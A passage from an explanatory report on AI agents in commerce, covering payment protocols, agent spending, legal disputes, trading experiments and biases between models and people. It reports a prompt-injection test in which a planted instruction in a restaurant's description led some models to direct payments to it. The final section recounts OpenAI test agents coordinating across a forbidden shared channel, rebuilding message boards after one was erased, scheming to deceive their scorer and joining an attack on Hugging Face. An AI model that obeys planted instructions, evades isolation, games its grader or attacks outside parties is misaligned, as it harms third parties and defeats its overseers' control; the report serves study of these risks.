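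The cart maker also needs to know that the agent acts for the chain. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for this with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. It uses "mandates", cryptographically signed records that let others check who signed them and whether anyone has altered them. An Intent Mandate might authorise up to 400 carts for at most $60,000, and a Cart Mandate covers the particular order. The seller must also sign the checkout it offers. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026), the specification also describes how to bring the mandates and receipts together in a dispute.

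The chain can then pay by card or through one of several newer systems. Card networks have added ways to identify an agent and record what the shopper authorised. The Machine Payments Protocol, from the payment firms Stripe and Tempo, is meant for purchases between machines. Dune's *Market Data Feeds* describes how an agent can authorise a spending limit at the start of a session and make many tiny payments within it. Visa has contributed a version of the protocol for cards.

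Another system, x402, suits purchases of a few cents. For example, the chain's agent could use it to buy a five-cent credit report on the cart maker before ordering.

1. The agent requests the report from a credit agency's website.
2. The site replies with a price and the code 402, "Payment Required", which had long existed in the web's standards but was hardly ever used.
3. The agent repeats the request and attaches a signed authorisation to pay.
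4. A company called a facilitator checks the authorisation, records the transfer on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and pays the ledger's fee. The agency sends the report.

### Where a person has to sign

Of these standards, only AP2 is built around a person's signed authorization. MCP and A2A carry requests but are not designed to prove that anyone approved a purchase. Even under AP2, a manager can sign an Intent Mandate in advance and not be present when the agent places the order.

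De Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out that the protocols sign the transaction but not the decision that led to it. If the manager wanted small carts and the agent ordered large ones, every signature could still be valid.

With x402, the agent signs the payment itself. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis by the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) notes that the process has no place for a confirmation step or a review queue. The owner's main control is therefore probably how much money she puts in the agent's wallet. Owners can list their agents in public registries, but listing is voluntary, nobody verifies the claims, and most participants don't register. A card payment, by contrast, can be traced to an account holder whom a bank has identified.

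### How much agents buy

x402 payments are public, so they provide the best current estimate of what agents spend on their own. Hodge found about $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments on three blockchains since May 2025, an average of 26 cents each. After he removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, $25.62 million remained.

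Much of the remainder comes from ordinary scripts, which leave the same record as agents, so Hodge used two tests. The lenient one counted any payer whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The strict one also required that the pattern last for months and that the payer appear in a public registry or buy from more than one seller. Of the $25.62 million, 7.5% (about $1.9 million) passed the lenient test and 0.6% (about $150,000) passed the strict one. Hodge estimates that agents currently spend roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month. In *Project Deal*, agents for 69 people traded just over $4,000 worth of goods in a week.

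These figures could easily be too low. As Hodge acknowledges, an agent that buys the same five-cent report every morning looks like a script under both tests. The estimate also covers only x402, because it is the only one of the four payment standards he compares whose full volume is public. Agents may be spending much more by card or through an assistant's checkout.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, on the blockchain Base over 280 days to June 2026 to see whether the money left the payer's control. In 21% of payments, which held 54% of the value, a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64% of payments passed between wallets in the same linked cluster. Some of this may be deliberate padding, and some may be a platform moving its customers' money between accounts.

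Real demand from outsiders therefore lies between $187,861, which demonstrably reached a listed service, and $20.3 million, which is everything that Ling and colleagues couldn't show to be circular. Padding the total is cheap because the facilitators pay the fees, which came to about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments, or roughly a quarter of a cent each.

There are also fewer sellers than the listings suggest. The main x402 catalogue listed 25,163 services on Base, but these belonged to only 811 distinct recipients, of which just 249 had ever earned at least $10. The payment system works, but its hundreds of millions of transactions are poor evidence that agents already do much business with each other.

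### Shops that turn agents away

Many websites still block automated programs but admit people. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues, at the Toronto company Evolutionairy AI, tested the sites of 555 merchants with two programs that identified themselves as automated. Neither program could read the home page at 105 of the sites, or 18.9%. The share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retailers and 43% for the 35 travel sites. In a closer test of four large merchants, three blocked the programs from the pages with offers.

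Sites may treat an unknown research program worse than a well-known assistant, so these rates may overstate the barriers that popular agents face. But an agent that can load a home page may still be unable to complete a purchase. For newly added sites, one large network now blocks bots it classifies as agents from pages with ads by default. Advertisers pay for human attention, so publishers have little reason to admit agents that ignore the ads.

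Even when agents can access a site, they may not find enough information to make a decision. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues describe a resort whose page gave a nightly rate that included a mandatory charge but didn't mention tax. An agent with a fixed budget couldn't tell whether a three-night stay was affordable. A human guest with the same information could choose to risk going over her own budget, but an agent that took that risk would be overstepping its instructions. Of 330 merchants with online stores, only 18 published enough for the program to work out the full price.

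Companies that tried to move shopping away from merchants' sites have also had trouble. In March 2026, the company behind one large AI assistant scaled back its in-chat checkout and sent buyers to the merchants' own checkouts instead. For now, an agent often has to use pages designed for people. If a shop blocks agents that identify themselves, developers have a reason to make their agents look like human visitors.

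### Amazon against Perplexity

A US court case depended partly on Perplexity's choice not to label its AI shopping assistant. The assistant is part of Perplexity's browser, Comet, and can log in to a user's Amazon account, compare products and place orders. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to attach a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

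Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a judge ordered a temporary ban on the assistant, but it never took effect because the courts suspended it during Perplexity's appeal (Mondaq, *Who's Really At The Keyboard?*, 2026). On 4 August, a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled the ban and sent the case back to the lower court (*Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, 2026, opinion by Judge Smith).

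The panel thought Amazon was unlikely to win because the law concerns access by a person, and the assistant is a tool. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the central finding: "it was the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers". Information from the screen and the assistant's instructions passed through the customer's own device, which helped Perplexity.

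Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full court later that month to reconsider the panel's decision. Shops can still forbid agents in their terms of service, sue for breach of contract, and block them technically. But on the panel's reasoning, a customer who shops through an agent is the one visiting the shop, even if she never looks at the page.

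### What a delegate needs to know

The panel's view of the agent as the customer's tool fits how economists have begun to analyse agents. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, describes an agent as a delegate that a person uses either because it decides better than she would or because it decides about as well, or even somewhat worse, for far less effort. Agents will probably also take on jobs that people wouldn't otherwise attempt, such as collecting dozens of quotes for a small repair.

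How well an agent represents someone depends on how much it has to know about what that person wants. A home seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, but a buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout, the noise and the likely resale value, and may be unable to say how much each matters until she sees a particular house. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between the principal being unable to state what she wants and the agent misunderstanding what she has stated. Either failure could explain the duplicate snowboard in *Project Deal*.

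An agent should therefore know when to stop and ask. Asking keeps the principal in control, but it also brings back some of the delay the agent was supposed to remove. The sales manager who takes until Friday to approve an offer will take just as long to answer his own agent. A firm in a hurry will be tempted to let its agent ask less often, and people who meant to delegate only the negotiating could gradually delegate the decisions too.

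Shahidi and colleagues allow that cheaper transactions may not be good for everyone. If every buyer's agent requests fifty quotes, for instance, sellers may receive far more enquiries than orders. Each buyer gains by using an agent, but all of them may end up with slower or worse service. The owners of large platforms can also exclude rival agents and keep more of the gains. One of the five researchers works for Amazon, but the chapter states that its views are not the company's.

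### Project Deal's four markets

Anthropic ran *Project Deal* as four simultaneous markets, with the same employees and belongings in each. Everyone's agent had $100 to spend. In two markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know about this difference or which market's deals would be carried out. After they had filled in a survey, Anthropic revealed that the real market was one of the all-Opus ones, where agents had made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items. People then exchanged the goods.

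Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These are large differences, since the median price across the four markets was $12. In the mixed markets, the same person also closed about two more deals when represented by Opus than by Haiku. An Opus agent sold a folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent representing the same seller sold it to the same buyer for $38.

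People barely noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku agents. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 while deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. An average near 4 could hide unfair deals in both directions, but other answers also suggest that people saw little difference. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

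The owner of the $38 bike couldn't have known from an ordinary sale that another agent would have got $65, so she would have had no reason to replace her agent even if the market had allowed it. Tougher instructions wouldn't have helped her much either. Some people told their agents to bargain hard, but this made no statistically significant difference to how often they sold or, after Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices, to how much they received. The model, which Anthropic chose in this trial, mattered more than the tactics.

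None of the four markets had people bargaining for themselves, so *Project Deal* can't show that agents deal better with each other than with people, or that the employees would have made fewer deals face to face. It does show that agents can complete many small trades that the people they represent are willing to honour, and 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service. However, the participants were volunteers from the company that makes the model, trading with colleagues, and had little reason to cheat.

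### Magentic Marketplace

Microsoft's trial was larger but entirely simulated. Bansal and colleagues created up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors, and gave each its own agent. A customer's agent searched for businesses, asked about prices and features, received offers and paid. The customer might want a particular dish and outdoor seating, and an order that lacked either was worth nothing to her. The benefit to a customer was

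*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*,

where *V* is the value of getting everything she wanted, *F* is 1 if the order met all her requirements and 0 if it didn't, and *P* is the price. The researchers set *V* at twice the average price of the items. If her meal costs $20 on average, *V* is $40. An agent that finds it for $18 at a restaurant with outdoor seating gains her $22. If the restaurant has no outdoor seating, she loses $18.

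Agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total benefit when a perfect search tool gave them the three best matches. They did worse with an ordinary keyword search, but the commercial models still did better than picking at random among restaurants that served the dish, or picking the cheapest of them without checking for outdoor seating. The agents did better because they could ask about seating, and a business's agent could answer with almost no effort. A person could get the same information by telephone, but few would call a dozen restaurants to ask.

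More choice generally made the agents' decisions worse. When the search returned 100 results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, the least affected model, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they found.

Some agents were also easy to deceive. In one test, a business planted a false instruction in its description telling customers' agents to choose it. In others, it invented awards or warned of food poisoning at its competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly everything, but false instructions often got GPT-4o and two small open models to send all their payments to the business that planted them. A person might also believe the invented awards, but would be very unlikely to obey an instruction in a restaurant's description to eat there.

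The most relevant finding for human sellers is that agents accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and hardly ever the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Where offers are equally good, the customer loses nothing if the agent takes the first. But an agent that behaves this way will have bought its carts elsewhere long before the cart maker's sales manager replies on Friday, so it can end up dealing mostly with machines even if it has no preference for them.

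This habit is easier to correct than a real difference in ability. The marketplace could hold all offers until a deadline and show them together, as frequent batch auctions would on a stock exchange. An owner could also tell her agent to wait for a set number of offers. The models in the trial date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

Like *Project Deal*, the trial had no human buyers or sellers. The researchers compared the agents with fixed rules and a calculated best result, and left markets that mix people and agents to future work. They note that the same steps of searching, negotiating and paying would work for a human user. It would therefore be fairly easy to replace some of the restaurants' agents with people and compare how agents deal with humans and with each other.

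### A separate economy for agents

People could also decide in advance how closely to connect agents' markets to their own. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of linked markets where agents trade with each other a "sandbox economy". Such an economy may be planned or emerge without a plan, and it is more or less permeable depending on how much it and the outside economy affect each other. If it were fully permeable, agents would in effect be taking part in the ordinary economy. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, expect a large, unplanned and highly permeable agent economy unless someone acts.

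Separating the agents' market from everyone else's would mainly protect people from sudden failures, and might contain the damage from a crash like the one in May 2010. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents their own currency, with some human supervision wherever they exchange it for ordinary money.

In their example, two agents want the same holiday accommodation for their users. If one gives way, the other pays it in the agent currency, which the first agent can spend on a request its user cares about more. If the currency collapsed, the users would lose some bargaining power but would not directly lose their savings. An error in agents' payments on x402, by contrast, costs real money immediately, because by Hodge's count 99.6% of the value moves in USDC, a digital token designed to be worth one US dollar.

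The barrier can't be complete, because "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless". Agents have to obtain hotel rooms and shopping carts from people and ordinary firms, and shocks can pass wherever goods and money do. The protection also weakens as more of the economy moves inside. Human supervision of the exchanges would slow trade, which is partly the intention, but firms might avoid supervision for that reason. Tomašev and colleagues point out that no single participant controls how permeable the system is. If a firm kept its agents behind the barrier while its competitors paid directly in dollars, it could lose business while protecting very few people.

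Separation would not make the agents equal either. Tomašev and colleagues expect "high-frequency negotiation", in which personal assistants bargain with each other constantly, and they worry that people with stronger assistants will pull further ahead. Opus gained about $2.50 on a typical item in *Project Deal*. That is trivial on one deal, but over 400 deals a year it would come to $1,000. An agent currency could start everyone with the same amount, unlike ordinary money, but the stronger assistants would still get more for it.

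Some separation might also arise unplanned, if people and AIs have difficulty transacting with each other. This is close to the exclusion that Critch feared, and a deliberate barrier could have a similar effect on people who have no agent in the market. If a holiday home can be booked only in the agents' currency, people who have none of that currency cannot book it. Whoever sets the rules for exchanging the currency would control how far a crash could spread and how much of the agents' gains people could take out.

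## Whom language models and people prefer to deal with

In Microsoft's trial market, a slow human seller would have lost out because the agents usually took the first offer that arrived. A language model might also favor machines when choosing between human and machine offers. It might prefer the kind of prose that models write, whoever sends it, or it might treat a partner better after learning that the partner is an AI. People may add to the divide between humans and machines, because many of them cooperate less with a machine than with another person.

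Each of these effects would increase the share of deals made between machines, but the remedies differ. If models respond to wording, the sales manager at the cart maker can have a model write his offers, but that won't help him if models respond to the label "human". If people are the reluctant side, a lot depends on how developers design agents to treat them.

### Two descriptions of the same product

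Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested the effect of wording with 109 products from a shopping site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had one description by a person and one by a language model. A model then saw both, without being told who wrote them, and recommended one. The five models that wrote the model descriptions and made the recommendations were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and the open models Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen2.5. All of them date from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not hold for current models.

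The researchers tried to give the human and model descriptions the same content. For products, GPT-4 reduced the human text to a list of features, and a model wrote a new description from the list. For papers, the model read everything except the abstract and wrote its own abstract of about the same length. For films, the model received only the title and year, so its summary could cover different parts of the plot than the human one, which makes the film results the weakest evidence about the effect of wording alone.

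Model-written texts might simply be better, so Laurito and colleagues also recruited 13 research assistants. Six of them judged each set of items without knowing which texts a model had written. The table shows how often people and models chose the model-written version.

| | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
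| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The gap between the models' preferences and people's is largest for products, where the models strongly preferred descriptions that people mostly did not choose. People also leaned towards GPT-4's text for papers and films, so better writing may explain part of the models' preference there. There is almost no gap for GPT-3.5's film summaries.

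Laurito and colleagues treat the people's choices as a rough upper limit on how much of the models' preference reflects real quality. That seems reasonable for a shopper's taste, but a model could be picking up something useful that people skip over, such as a complete list of features. The researchers call the human test preliminary, and with six raters per set, one or two unusual people could shift the averages considerably.

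The order of the two texts mattered too. Llama recommended whichever product came first 73% of the time, and GPT-4 did the same with films. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, which stops the order from favouring either author but pulls the results towards 50%. Suppose a model takes the first text in 80% of cases regardless of content, and picks the model-written text in 90% of the rest. Over both orders it chooses the model-written text in

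0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58%

of cases, although it prefers that text 90% of the time when the content decides. The models' preference may therefore be stronger than the table suggests.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed the data and found that the order of the texts can outweigh everything else. In the 27 runs with usable records, models picked the same position both times on 8% to 84% of items, with a median of 40%. In one run, GPT-3.5 chose the second text nine times in ten. An offer's place in the agent's list could matter as much to a seller as who wrote it.

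### Why models choose model-written text

If each model prefers its own writing, a seller would have to guess which model the buyer uses, but if all models prefer model-written text in general, the seller could write with any good model.

Because the same five models wrote and chose, Żatuchin could separate the two possibilities. He measured an own-model premium:

premium = average share for a model's own texts − average share for other models' texts.

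On products, models chose their own descriptions 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions 77.5% of the time. Across all three sets, models favored their own text over other models' by 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The data would almost certainly have shown a difference of five points, but they can't rule out one of two or three. By contrast, each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. So the models share nearly all of the preference in this experiment.

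Familiarity is a likely reason. A language model works by giving each possible next word a probability. The perplexity of a text measures how much it surprises the model. For a text of *N* words to which the model gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models give higher marks to text with lower perplexity, whoever wrote it. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a model finds a text. It is 5 if every word had a one-in-five chance, and 20 if every word had a one-in-twenty chance. The preference for low perplexity would explain why using a different model as judge doesn't remove the bias, since models learn from much the same writing and text that one finds predictable probably looks predictable to another.

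Evidence from summaries also suggests that style explains the preference more than quality does. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that models preferred machine-written summaries to human ones, especially when the two overlapped less. They even preferred summaries by smaller models, which are unlikely to write better than the people did. Style may not fully explain the preference, though. Żatuchin cites work by Chen and others in which rewriting both answers in one style reduced models' preference for their own answers by only a third to a half.

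*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that this bias is unlikely to come from the training data, because models that merely copied human taste should have chosen products much as the research assistants did. But familiarity could produce the bias even if no human author had praised machine prose. A model might learn to predict text and then judge text partly by how predictable it is.

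The preference may matter less for an order of shopping carts than for a job application. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) notes that models favour their own work most clearly when they judge the quality of free-form text. In its test of four models on tasks where compliance with the instructions can be checked, the effect was weak or absent. A purchasing agent can similarly check a cart's price, load limit and delivery date, but it has less to check when it compares two consultants' proposals.

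### Résumés

Many job applicants now use language models to polish their résumés, and employers use models to screen them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang had models compare résumés of similar quality and found that each model consistently preferred the ones it had written itself. On their measure, the bias against human-written résumés ranged from 67% to 82% across major commercial and open models.

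Researchers simulated hiring in 24 occupations in work last revised in June 2026. Applicants who wrote their résumés with the same language model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. If 10 in every 100 self-written résumés made the shortlist, 12 to 16 in every 100 of the model-written ones would. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. These figures come from a simulation, and real employers also use interviews, referrals and tests.

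Xu and colleagues report that models preferred their own résumés even to those written by other models, which seems to conflict with Żatuchin's result. The type of text may explain the difference. Żatuchin also examined data from Tan and others in which models chose between passages that answered a question, and found an own-model premium of about 15 points. In that experiment, a model's own passage also agreed with what the model already believed. Something similar might happen with résumés if a model rewriting one stresses the strengths it looks for as a judge.

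The bias seems fairly easy to reduce. Xu and colleagues cut it by more than half with simple measures that targeted the models' ability to recognise their own writing. Having a person approve the shortlist may be a weaker safeguard. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* describes hiring experiments in which people who worked with a moderately biased system copied its racial preferences almost exactly.

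Applicants can also use a model themselves, and then the bias mainly hurts those who can't or won't. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of using one a "gate tax". The tax is unfair to people who can't afford the best models, and wasteful for everyone else if the model's edits add no information. But an applicant who pays it still gets the job and the salary. In their more speculative scenario, only AI agents and the firms that own them have access to the best models, and they gradually come to deal mostly with each other. People could then no longer avoid the bias by paying for a model.

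Competition would work against this kind of preference, but not against the savings in time and effort behind the four-step argument. An employer that rejects good applicants because of their prose ends up with worse staff than a rival that doesn't. Laurito and colleagues cite the economist Gary Becker's result that perfect competition eliminates the effects of biased employers over time. They add that later models allow such effects to persist when, for instance, finding a new employer or employee is costly. Employers also have difficulty noticing the bias, because they rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed.

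### Partners labelled as human or AI

A model that likes machine prose might still treat people and machines alike when told which is which. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested the effect of labelling participants as human or machine. They adapted Solomon Asch's 1950s conformity experiments, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing others give the same wrong answer. The researchers gave 12 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, questions with one correct answer. Each model also saw seven other participants give the same wrong answer.

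Without labels, the models abandoned their own answer for the majority's in 13.3% of cases. In another version, the instructions told the model that it was an AI and that some participants were AIs and others humans. The rate rose to 17.4% when the seven were AIs. It was 11.8% when they were humans, which was not statistically distinguishable from the rate without labels. People showed a much larger effect in a 1990 experiment that Soffer and colleagues cite. Their agreement with an obviously wrong answer rose from 32% to 58% when the majority belonged to their own group, and fell to 8% when it belonged to another.

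The models discounted other outsiders much more than humans. When the researchers divided participants into meaningless blue and green groups, the rate fell to 4.2% for a majority of the other colour. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training models to defer to people may protect human opinions from being discounted. They also note that a model may assume unlabelled participants are human, in which case adding the label "human" would change little.

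A single ally who gives the correct answer makes it much easier for people to resist the majority, but this wasn't true of the models. Averaged over all the kinds of group tested, one correct outsider raised agreement with the model's own group from 16.7% to 21.4%. The increase was smallest where the groups were AIs and humans, but a person who objects to something several agents have agreed on can't count on persuading them just by being right.

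Asking the models to reason before answering cut the rate without labels in half, to 6.7%, and removed most of the effect of group membership. The remedy is simple, but Soffer and colleagues warn that firms may save money by choosing smaller models that answer immediately.

Agreeing with a wrong answer is also different from choosing whom to reward, which Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*. They put 64 agents into two groups and had each agent choose one of 13 ways to divide points between two others, where more for one meant less for the other. When everyone was an agent, the agents favoured their own group. When the researchers told the agents that the other group was all human, the favouritism disappeared under all three payoff schemes.

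The bias returned when the agents were unsure whether their partners were human. This uncertainty is common in commerce, because an agent that receives an email from the cart maker often can't tell whether the sales manager or his software wrote it. Wang and colleagues also found that someone can bring the bias back by tampering with an agent's beliefs about its partner, although safeguards reduced the risk.

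Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested six models in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Four models offered more to people than to AIs, one offered people less, and one showed no clear overall difference. With $10 to divide on its own behalf, a DeepSeek model offered about 37% to another AI and about 57% to a person. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, the only commercial model in the test, offered roughly 7% to another AI and 18% to a person.

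The higher offers to people could reflect kindness or a sensible effort to avoid rejection, since people often turn down low offers. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training on people's ratings has made some models too polite. All six models gave up a good part of their potential earnings, and they gave up more when the responder was human. A firm that lost money this way would want to correct it, so competition could reduce a bias in favour of people as well as one against them.

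Agents don't necessarily prefer partners similar to themselves either. In *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), agents with a particular personality chose partners with a similar one less often than they would have by chance.

### Stakes and track records

The agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment gave up nothing by acting on the labels, because they were dividing points between others. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, shows that labels have much less effect when agents can keep points for themselves. She put agents in small societies, usually of eight, with two arbitrary groups. In one version of the task, an agent split ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider. In the other, it could also keep points for itself. Among the twelve models with a substantial label effect, the label alone produced about 6 points of favouritism in the first version but only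 about 2 in the second.

Small changes to the instructions had a similar effect. With GPT-4.1 mini, removing the sentence "you receive nothing either way" cut the share of agents that gave everything to one side from over half to a quarter. When the agents could keep points, none gave everything to one side. A choice between two teams seems to prompt a model to play the role of a loyal member when it has no points to lose, but it largely stops doing so when loyalty means giving up points.

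This fits the idea that models reproduce the group behaviour described in their training text. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which are trained only to continue text, favoured their own group and disparaged others. Only some of the models with further training as assistants did. So the bias seems to come from human writing, and later training seems to suppress some of it. This doesn't explain why models preferred machine-written product descriptions, since those had no group labels. Familiarity seems a more likely reason for that preference.

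In the costly version of Chen's task, others' behaviour influenced the agents more than the label did. Watching group members favour each other for ten rounds raised favouritism by roughly 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of 15 OpenAI models. When Chen replaced these rounds with a script in which everyone shared equally, favouritism nearly vanished. When the script showed an agent's own group favouring the outsiders, agents on all 15 models favoured the outsiders too.

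An individual's record could also matter more to the agents than group membership. In one script, both groups favoured their own members, but one insider had been stingy to the agent and one outsider had been generous. The 11 stronger models gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest favoured the insider. When Chen also displayed the group labels, some mid-sized models moved back towards the insider. The agents also tended to stay with groups that had treated them well, and on eight of the 15 models, none accepted a free offer to move to another group.

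Chen's results are the best evidence here on current systems. When the agents created their own history, OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, divided its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also divided theirs evenly from the start. But after a scripted history in which each group favoured itself, GPT-6 Astra favoured its own group by 5.6 points and Sonnet 5.5 by 5.7. Opus 5.5 favoured its own by only 0.8, although it readily copied favouritism towards the other group.

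Chen's groups were arbitrary, and none of them separated AIs from humans. If the pattern also holds between AIs and humans, agents that regularly see other agents buying from machines may do the same, even with no initial preference for machines. A sales manager with a good record would still have a fair chance with the stronger models, provided they can see his record and link it to him.

### People's own reluctance

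People may pass up more deals than agents do. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dvorak and others in which 3,552 people played classic games, including the ultimatum game and the prisoner's dilemma. Those who knew they were playing with a language model showed less trust, fairness, cooperation and coordination than those who played with a person. The machine penalty therefore changes what people do with money or points at stake, beyond the dislike of machines they express in surveys.

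Guilt may be part of the reason. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* cites research in which people were more willing to exploit a machine than a person and felt less guilty about it. In the one-off trade between the chain and the cart maker, a buyer who would pay a human seller in full, partly because cheating would feel wrong, may cheat an AI sales agent with little hesitation. She would still be taking money from the cart maker's owners, but they are easier to forget when no person represents them.

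A machine may also do worse because it plays differently, as in the silent games where a robot and a disguised algorithm got similar results. To separate this from the effect of people's beliefs about the partner, researchers can keep the partner the same and change only what they tell people about it. *When Trust Collides* (2025) did this with 30 participants, who each played 150 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against language-model agents. They played in three blocks, each with a different declared identity for the opponent, and in one block the researchers told them it was a real person. The payoffs were the same as in the cart example.

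Most games in this research also don't let players talk, although talking is one of the strongest ways for people to sustain cooperation. *Playing Against the Machine* cites earlier findings that people who discuss a dilemma beforehand make commitments and mostly keep them. Its own 2026 experiment tests whether talking also helps when the partner is an AI. Some participants can't send messages, some exchange them once before each repeated game, and others do so before every round. Real buyers and sellers talk, so a penalty found in silent games could overstate how badly they would get on when trading.

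Hiding that a partner is a machine can remove the machine penalty, but it deceives people. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to remove it without deception in *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly*, a study with 1,152 participants. Fair-minded agents overcame the penalty, but agents that always cooperated did not. An agent that always cooperates is easy to exploit, and people seem to feel less guilt about exploiting a machine, so its cooperation may encourage them to do so.

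*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* reports experiments in which rewards and punishments also reduced people's bias against partners they took for machines. Commerce has many such incentives, including late fees, deposits and repeat orders, so the bias may be smaller there than in a laboratory game between strangers.

Some distrust of a firm's agent is also reasonable. The same overview cites work by Köbis and others showing that people find it easier to be dishonest when they delegate to a machine, because it may carry out instructions that a human representative would refuse. A sales manager who is wary of the chain's purchasing agent may therefore distrust the people who instructed it rather than machines in general.

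## Large groups of language-model agents: a joint attack and many failures to cooperate

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together for several days without permission, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret code called a flag. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other.

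*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of how the agents coordinated. The three investigators, from the independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning the agents wrote before acting. OpenAI set the dates for the inquiry, agreed its seven questions with the investigators and could redact non-public information.

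The three also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They warn that it may have made the agents look better coordinated or better intentioned than they were.

### How the agents found each other

ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. An agent with an impossible task tends to look for ways to cheat. On the evening of 8 July, one such agent noticed that others were using the same internal store of software packages and left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, or about ten a minute.

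About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and says the agents ran with reduced safeguards.

Agents had used similar message boards in training since May. OpenAI erased an earlier one on 6 July by switching to a fresh copy of the package store, and within two days agents had set up two more. The agent that started the main board didn't know about the other one.

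The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But after reading the ExploitGym paper, they believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail anyone who hadn't used the specified flaw. This belief spread through the board along with useful discoveries, and hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's scorer never checked the transcripts, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

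### Who proposed, who followed and who declined

About ten hours after the board opened, an agent joined with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget. The founder sent it detailed notes. The newcomer then became the main coordinator of the work on deceiving the scorer, and while active it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, directly or through others.

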